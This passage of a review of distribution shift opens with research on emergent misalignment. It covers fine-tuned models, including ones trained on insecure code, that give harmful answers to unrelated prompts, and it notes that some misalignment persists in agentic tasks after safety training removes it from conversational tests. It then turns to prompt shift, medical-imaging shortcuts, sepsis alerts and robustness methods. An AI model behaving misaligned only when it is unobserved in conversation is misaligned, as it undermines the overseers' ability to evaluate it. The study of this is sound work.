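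They also found that fine-tuning tended to move the hidden states of training and test questions in similar directions, especially when the two had been similar beforehand. Bakman and colleagues tested whether this similarity causes misalignment by making the hidden states of the training questions less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. Models trained this way also learned the training answers less well, with an average loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning. The weaker learning may account for some of the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increases as training loss falls.

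Similarity to the training data explains less when a prompt changes but keeps its meaning. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the eight standard questions, and the harmfulness of the answers to each question varied by more than 50 points on average. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06, and predicted the effects of paraphrasing only slightly better. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts predicted both kinds of change better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. However, like Zhang and colleagues' method, it required a model that was already fine-tuned.

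The relation is also not always specific to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested models that were not fine-tuned but were told to act evil. In three of four models, this instruction did not produce the strong negative correlation between distance and harmfulness seen after fine-tuning. In Olmo 3.1, however, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code. For that model, the prompts closest to the code data may have been easier to answer harmfully regardless of fine-tuning.

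The experiments on distance and context confusion used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and small sets of sample answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, and they studied hidden states in only two Qwen models. Developers of leading models combine many datasets with reinforcement learning, which could weaken these effects or create other triggers. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to those conditions. After safety training on conversations, their models no longer misbehaved in conversational tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the models carried out tasks.

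## Evidence from user logs and working systems

Researchers designed or selected most of the shifts in the earlier sections. Records of real use show how large shifts are in practice and which kinds occur together. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere may have different scanners, older patients and more cases of the disease, all at the same time. Nobody can keep the patients the same and change only the scanner, so the causes of a failure are hard to separate.

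### Changes in what users ask

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, looked for such shifts in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the use of their data. The researchers kept the first message and first reply from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

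- **Time:** twelve equal parts in date order, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on how early people first appeared in the data and how many prompts a day they sent. Internet addresses stood in for people.
- **Place:** nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The LENS framework pairs a training set from one part of the data with test prompts from another. Of the 192 pairs, 64 differ by time, 56 by user group and 72 by place. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models.

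They measured the shift in each pair with MAUVE, which sorts texts into clusters of similar content and compares how common each cluster is in the two collections. The score is 1 if the collections match and close to 0 if they barely overlap. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 over time and 0.05 between places.

The figure for places probably reflects individual habits as well as regional ones. Both published sample prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, so one user could have written both. A sample prompt from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts.

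The size of a shift also depends on how it is measured. Perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well, was no higher for prompts from another user group than for random prompts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that broad pretraining affects this measure.

The researchers also read 90 pairs of prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, while earlier ones were more casual. Heavy users often reused a template. These contrasts are sharper than usual because the researchers chose typical training prompts and the test prompts least like them.

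### What a 73% loss rate means

To see whether these shifts matter, Seegmiller and Preum compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target month, user group or place. For shifts over time, the oracle's training data also included all earlier months. For each pair of models, GPT-4o compared their answers to 100 test prompts and picked the better answer or declared a tie. The table gives averages over the three base models.

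| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The paper's abstract describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This figure is the average share of comparisons the models lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy. An answer can lose by being slightly less detailed, so a model could lose most of its comparisons and still be useful.

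Seegmiller and Preum do not report a loss rate for pairs without a shift. If two models are equally good and the judge is unbiased, each should lose half of the comparisons that are not ties, or about 41% of all comparisons for time and 45% for user groups and places. For time, the models lost about 4 percentage points more often than this, and for user groups and places, about 43 points more often. Researchers could measure the baseline directly by training two models on separate samples from the same group and having GPT-4o compare them.

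Loss rates rose with the gap between the training months and the test month, which suggests that time has a real effect. The effect can't be very large, because each base model's loss rates varied by about 5 points across all the time settings, and chance alone produces a standard deviation of about that much with 100 prompts per comparison.

The results for user groups are harder to explain, because user groups differ less than months do by MAUVE, yet the loss rate is twice as high. This may be partly because the oracles are trained on different kinds of data. An oracle for month 5 trains on months 0 to 5, so much of its data comes from the same months as that of the model it is compared with, whereas an oracle for a user group trains only on that group.

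Differences in the quality of the groups' training data cannot explain the high loss rates. If one group's data were better, the model trained on it would win on both groups' prompts. Every pair of groups appears in both directions, so these results would cancel out. A bias towards whichever answer comes first is also an unlikely explanation. The paper doesn't report swapping the order, but such a bias should also have affected the comparisons over time.

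Repeated prompts may be part of the answer. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training set but took both from the same group of users. If heavy users sent many versions of one template, the oracle may have trained on near copies of its test prompts, a form of sample contamination. Testing the oracle on users whose prompts were all excluded from training would show how much this matters.

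WildChat's users wrote their prompts to OpenAI's models, so LENS simulates deployment by replaying those prompts to other models. The logs are good evidence that prompts change, but the loss rates are much weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants, because each LENS model was fine-tuned on at most 10,000 prompts from a narrow part of the data.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Medicine has a longer record of testing models at new sites. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives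 an AUC of 0.5.

| Training images | New images from the training hospitals | Images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the rest. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily use this shortcut, since another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Within each hospital, where the shortcut doesn't help, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

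Zech and colleagues tested the cause by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, scores rose on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger causal evidence than real hospital data usually provides.

Despite the shortcut, the joint network had the highest score of the three at Indiana. However, the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores are imprecise. The clearer harm is that the internal test made the network look much better than it was.

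DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Several research groups had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models this way, the models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

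X-rays often carry a small marker showing which side of the body is which, and the two sources used different styles of marker. When the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, the models' predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the models had learned to use the markers.

These models could have scored well at a new hospital and still relied on shortcuts. Networks could also recognise patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a shortcut based on it will pass an external test. Careful data collection can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a collection compiled by computer scientists, but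 not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Sepsis alerts in working hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection that doctors need to treat early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from the software company Epic, which hundreds of US hospitals were using, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and related reports, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

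Some of this gap comes from a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model was therefore tested on a different target as well as on different patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other validations of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These factors tend to occur together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

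Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four health systems that had all tuned it locally, using the scores it had produced during care for 227,091 patient encounters. The table shows the results with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

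| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, so the new one is clearly better. Local tuning may have helped, but Epic also changed the type of model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. The 2026 validation used the same definition, which probably favoured the new version.

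Even after local tuning, the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Label shift also changes how much doctors can trust an alert. At MetroHealth's threshold, 96% of patients without sepsis trigger no alert, yet most alerts are false because sepsis is so rare there. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, about half of the alerts would be correct, given the same rates of detection and false alarms.

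The AUCs do not show which sites the model suits best. Half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less, and brief visits for minor problems may be easy to tell apart from sepsis. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before results from a routine blood test were available.

### Pretraining on radiology scans

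The first version of Epic's model is a form of logistic regression and the second combines many decision trees, so neither is a large pretrained network. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) tested such networks in *nnFoundation*. They pretrained two on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans from 125 sources, after removing scans that also appeared in their test datasets. In seven tests of distribution shift, they fine-tuned each network to outline structures in one dataset, then tested it on another that differed in site, scanner and patients.

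The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. Retention is the share of the original score that remains on the new dataset. CURIA and Merlin are earlier pretrained models.

| Model | Original dataset | New dataset | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | – | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |
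| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| nnFoundation (convolutional network) | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |

Pretraining raised the score on new datasets by 4.5 points but retention by only 1.4 percentage points. If nnFoundation had retained 87.4%, like the model trained from scratch, it would still have scored about 73.8 on the new datasets. So roughly three-quarters of its gain on them came from higher overall accuracy, and the rest from losing a smaller share of that accuracy. Image classifiers usually follow the same pattern. Retention alone would be a poor basis for choosing a model, since CURIA retained slightly more than Merlin but scored almost 8 points lower on the new datasets.

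The developers ran these tests themselves. Outside partners also found that pretraining helped on their own data, by varying amounts. Harsy and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from the number of scans, their diversity or the way they were selected. They also tested only on existing scans, so the results do not show how the models would perform in daily clinical work.

### Tables of data from new populations

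Hospitals, banks and governments keep much of their data in tables. A tabular foundation model takes labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows without further training, much as a language model learns from examples in a prompt. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on three US datasets. One task was to predict whether people in the South had voted, using labelled data from the rest of the country. The others involved loan repayment and lead levels in children's blood.

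AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, depending on the model and dataset. Models that scored higher in distribution also tended to score higher out of distribution, as with earlier tabular models.

The paper is less reliable on what causes the losses. It calls label shift the most important kind, but it reports the largest losses on the blood-lead data, where the shift was in household poverty. The loan dataset, its example of label shift, must also involve some other change, because a pure label shift would leave a fixed model's AUC unchanged. AUC compares people who repaid with people who did not, so it does not depend on how common each group is. The comparison of pretraining on real and synthetic tables is also doubtful, because the paper groups Google's TabFM with models pretrained on real data but describes that model's training data as synthetic.

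A model's performance can vary more between groups within a population than between populations. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for TabPFN, a widely used tabular model, in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Its average score was 79.6 within a state and 78.2 across states. For the group on which it did worst, it scored 66.8 within a state and 64.2 across states. Moving to another state therefore lowered the average by about 1.4 points, while the worst group's score was already about 13 points below the average within a state.

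## Trials of methods meant to improve robustness

Most methods for improving robustness are based on an explanation of why models fail under shift, so a trial of a method can also test the explanation. The results also depend on tuning, and developers usually have to tune a model without labelled data from the setting where people will use it.

### DomainBed

In domain generalisation, a model trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then make predictions in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software for comparing methods on this task under equal conditions. The study trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. Ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimises the average error, performed about as well as or better than the eight specialised methods,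 including invariant risk minimisation and domain-adversarial training.

Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead probably comes from a larger network and data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of images. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every method had the same advantages.

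PACS has four domains, which leaves only three for training. That is probably too few for invariant risk minimisation to rule out every spurious feature, so this result does not show that spurious correlations are harmless.

### Choosing a model without target data

Every method has settings to tune, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. They compared three such rules:

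- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the target resembles those domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation withholds each training domain in turn, trains on the rest and tests on the missing one. It assumes that the target differs from the training domains much as they differ from each other.
- Oracle selection uses labelled target data, which a developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 tries per method and do not consider it a valid benchmark.

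The earlier example with two noisy features shows how much the rule matters. Suppose feature 2 has mean y in one training domain and mean 0 in another. A classifier that weights both features equally is right 96.3% of the time in the first domain and 81.4% in the second, for an average of 88.9%. A classifier that uses only feature 1 is right 84.1% of the time in both, so training-domain validation selects the one that uses both features. Its accuracy drops to 50.0% in a new domain where feature 2 has mean −y.

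Leave-one-domain-out validation selects the better method here. Ordinary training on the first domain gives weights of 1 and 4, which score 67.3% on the second. Training on the second domain gives a classifier that uses only feature 1, which scores 84.1% on the first. Ordinary training therefore averages 75.7%, compared with 84.1% for a method that always ignores feature 2. Even when a specialised method finds the more robust classifier, the selection rule can lead the developer to discard it.

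The reported leads of newer methods over ordinary training are modest. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives average PACS scores of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 87.3% for GMoE, the best method in the comparison. But ordinary training had already reached 85.7% in DomainBed, so better tuning might remove about half of GMoE's lead. GMoE also has a different network design, which may account for some of the rest.

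The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat ordinary training on three datasets when the pretrained network stayed frozen. With the whole network fine-tuned, it scored 95.0% on PACS photographs, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. Photographs are the easiest PACS domain, so this test left little room for improvement.

Papers still select models in different ways. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses training-domain validation, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results with oracle selection, so their scores are not directly comparable.

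### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step, it measures each group's loss L, multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηL), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, an η of 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights change gradually.

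The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of their losses, so it cannot exceed the worst group's loss. Group-robust training therefore protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but not against new groups. The developer has to know in advance which groups matter and label the training examples by group.

Group-robust training can fail when a network memorises its training data. Once the network fits every training image, all the groups have almost no loss, so the algorithm has no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues got their good result on Waterbirds by combining group-robust training with early stopping, which is further evidence that memorisation helps shortcuts persist.

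### Retraining the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer. They then train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group, so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the answer. They found that this could match or beat much more elaborate methods on standard tests of spurious correlations.

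In the two-feature example, ordinary training gives weights of 1 and 4, and accuracy falls to 9.0% when feature 2 changes sign. In a balanced dataset, feature 2 is equally likely to agree or disagree with the answer, so the best weights are 1 and 0. A model retrained on that dataset uses the same features but scores 84.1% after the sign change.

A new last layer can only recombine what the earlier layers already compute, so the success of retraining it suggests that the network had often learned the core feature but given it too little weight. The network may have learned that feature in pretraining, since these networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet. Retraining the last layer should help much less if the network never learned the core feature, as in Shah and colleagues' theorem about simplicity bias.

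The developer still needs to know which cue is misleading, but only has to label a small dataset by group.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Developers may reach different conclusions about which method to use depending on which published benchmark they consult. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

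Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems must rank the methods similarly. For the third requirement, they measure how much a spurious correlation contributes to a task's difficulty by

K = log(p_reweighted / p_ordinary),

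where p is the probability that a model assigns to the right answers for the worst test group. The reweighted model gives examples from small groups more weight in training. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The negative value means that reweighting reduced accuracy on the worst group in NICO++, so a spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty there. This could explain why a remedy for shortcuts does badly on that dataset. The language dataset MultiNLI failed the third requirement, and one image benchmark failed all three.

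One proposed way to choose a method is to take the one that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the developer's dataset. On six of eight datasets, this beat the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but the mean gain was only about a third of a percentage point. Computing K also requires group labels, so the developer must already know about the spurious correlation.

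### Several shifts at once

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They combined three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation that held in all but 1% of examples, types of example that were rare in training, and types that were absent from it. They produced these shifts by selecting images from five controlled datasets, and added three real-world datasets of wildlife, satellite and tissue images.

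| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ResNet18) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Data augmentation (average of four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group-robust training | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

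Pretraining on ImageNet helped every method and gave a larger gain than any specialised method. Augmentation was the best type of method overall, but on the real-world data it raised average accuracy only for pretrained networks. Seven models that classified the images without further training, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the real-world ones. Jeon and colleagues used the prompts that gave the best results, so other prompts would give even lower averages. Changing the prompt shifted one model's accuracy on a dataset of simple shapes by 37 points.

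Spurious correlations were the hardest of the three shifts, and combining one with another shift barely lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others. This seems to conflict with the differing results on Waterbirds and NICO++. But augmentation also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so part of its benefit may be greater accuracy in general rather than effective robustness.

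Augmentation needs no group labels, but the developer has to know which changes do not affect the correct answer. Altering colours is safe for a model that identifies shapes but not for one that judges whether fruit is ripe. Several of the controlled shifts involved colour, which may have favoured augmentation methods that alter it.

### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model less robust. Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

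θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after,

where α is between 0 and 1. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, this raised accuracy on five related shifted tests by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, it gained 2 to 23 points. The averaged model is the same size as the original, so it costs no more to run.

The two-feature example shows why the average can be a good compromise. Suppose the pretrained weights are 1 and 0, and fine-tuning changes them to 1 and 4. Averaging the two sets equally gives weights of 1 and 2.

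| Weights on features 1 and 2 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when feature 2 is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (before) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 and 2 (average) | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| 1 and 4 (after) | 98.7% | 67.3% |

Averaging recovers about half of the lost robustness and lowers training accuracy by only 0.4 points, because the last increases in the weight on feature 2 add little accuracy in training.

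Averaging the weights of two unrelated deep networks usually gives a useless model. Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights can work because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays fairly close to them. The gains support the view that fine-tuning damages useful features or gives them too little weight, but they don't show which of these happens.

The developer doesn't need to know what the shift will be, but the original model must already handle it well. Finding the best α for a particular shift requires data from the target distribution, and Wortsman and colleagues suggest 0.5 when there are none.

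### Making prompts matter less

Some methods reduce prompt sensitivity without retraining the model. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 52 language tasks with eight open models.

Batch calibration subtracts from each answer's score the average log probability the model gives that answer over a batch of questions. This removes a bias towards "yes" if "yes" and "no" are right equally often, but if "yes" is right 90% of the time, it also removes a correct tendency to favour "yes". Seleznyov and colleagues found the method very fragile when some answers were much more common than others. It therefore needs a good estimate of how common each answer will be, and label shift can change these frequencies.

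A template ensemble combines a model's results on the same question put in several formats. The researchers tested a version with majority voting on two leading models of the time, using ten of the tasks. The table gives the average spread across formats.

| Model | Spread without voting | Spread with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 points | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 points | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
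| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The larger models were much more stable, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the stability to scale, but the larger models were also trained differently from the smaller ones.

Voting raised each large model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. This is unsurprising, because voting makes wrong answers more consistent as well as right ones. With two possible answers and five independent votes, voting raises a 70% chance of being right to 84% but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Voting can be used without knowing which format a user will choose, but the model has to answer every question several times.

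Fine-tuning on varied formats was less successful. Seleznyov and colleagues found that a small amount of this fine-tuning improved robustness only slightly, and that adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions led to larger spreads and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone.

### Training on many phrasings

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tried more extensive fine-tuning. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from unseen types of task. Training on several templates usually helped, especially when each batch (the examples used for one update of the weights) contained only one template. For Llama3.2-1B, this raised the score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale of 0 to 1. But with every method they tested, the gap between the best and worst templates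 was still 40% to 57% of the models' performance. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference.

Two more complex methods rarely beat this simple one. One penalises differences between the model's predictions for different phrasings. It made the Llama models more consistent on held-out examples from the training tasks, but not on new types of task. The other is meant to give prompts with the same meaning similar hidden states. It did so at the answer, but had little or no such effect at the end of the prompt. Both methods therefore improved what they were designed to improve without making the models reliably more robust. Sadrieh and Štefánik only partly tuned some of the methods' settings, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

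In his master's thesis, Sadrieh tested whether different phrasings of the same examples change a model's weights in different directions. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings called for opposite changes. Averaging the changes discarded about a fifth of their total size.

He therefore developed two ways of merging the changes. One drops very small changes, checks whether most of the phrasings increase or decrease each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. For example, if four phrasings produce changes of +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, ordinary averaging gives +0.2 and this method gives +0.3. In the models in which he trained all the weights, merging nearly halved the variance in results on individual examples and reduced accuracy only slightly. Other training methods raised average scores but did not reliably reduce this variance.

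The improvement suggests that conflicts between phrasings contribute to per-example instability, but the 57% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If five phrasings each pushed every weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on about 94% of weights, so even phrasings that mostly agree can produce many conflicts. The result also probably depends on using very small models. In the related paper, Sadrieh and Štefánik fully trained only the models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and trained a small set of added weights for the larger ones.

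Training on many phrasings assumes that the developer can collect or write phrasings similar enough to those that users will choose.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It doesn't change the model's accuracy. It requires a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each of these questions, the method computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If this score is 0.8, the set for a new question contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2.

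If the new question comes from the same distribution as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold, however inaccurate the model is. This argument fails under shift. If the new questions are harder and the model assigns the right answer a probability below 0.2 on a quarter of them, the sets contain the right answer only 75% of the time.

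*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold using unlabelled prompts from the target domain. The method converts prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from target ones. Calibration questions that resemble the target get more weight in setting the threshold. The method also adds one imaginary question with an infinite score and gives it the largest weight of any real question.

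The imaginary question makes the method produce larger answer sets when it has little relevant data. Suppose only eight calibration questions resemble the target, each with the same weight as the imaginary question, and the others have almost none. The imaginary question then has a ninth of the total weight, or about 11%. This exceeds the 10% allowed for errors, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer, which guarantees that it includes the right one but makes it useless.

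The adjusted method doesn't fully restore the guarantee. Lin, Li and colleagues proved that the chance of including the right answer is at least 90% minus a term that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two domains. This term is small if similar prompts have similar score distributions, but checking that requires labelled target data. The method's weights, like others computed from text, also can't correct for omitted variables.

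The study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With the standard method, every model had some pairs on which coverage, the share of answer sets containing the right answer, was well below 90%. For several models, coverage was below 90% on more than half of the pairs. The adjusted method raised median coverage for every model and helped most where coverage had been lowest, but it made the sets slightly larger, and coverage on some pairs remained below 90%. The method needs enough target prompts to estimate the shift, so it suits a company with a log of its users' questions better than a developer that has no prompts from its future users.
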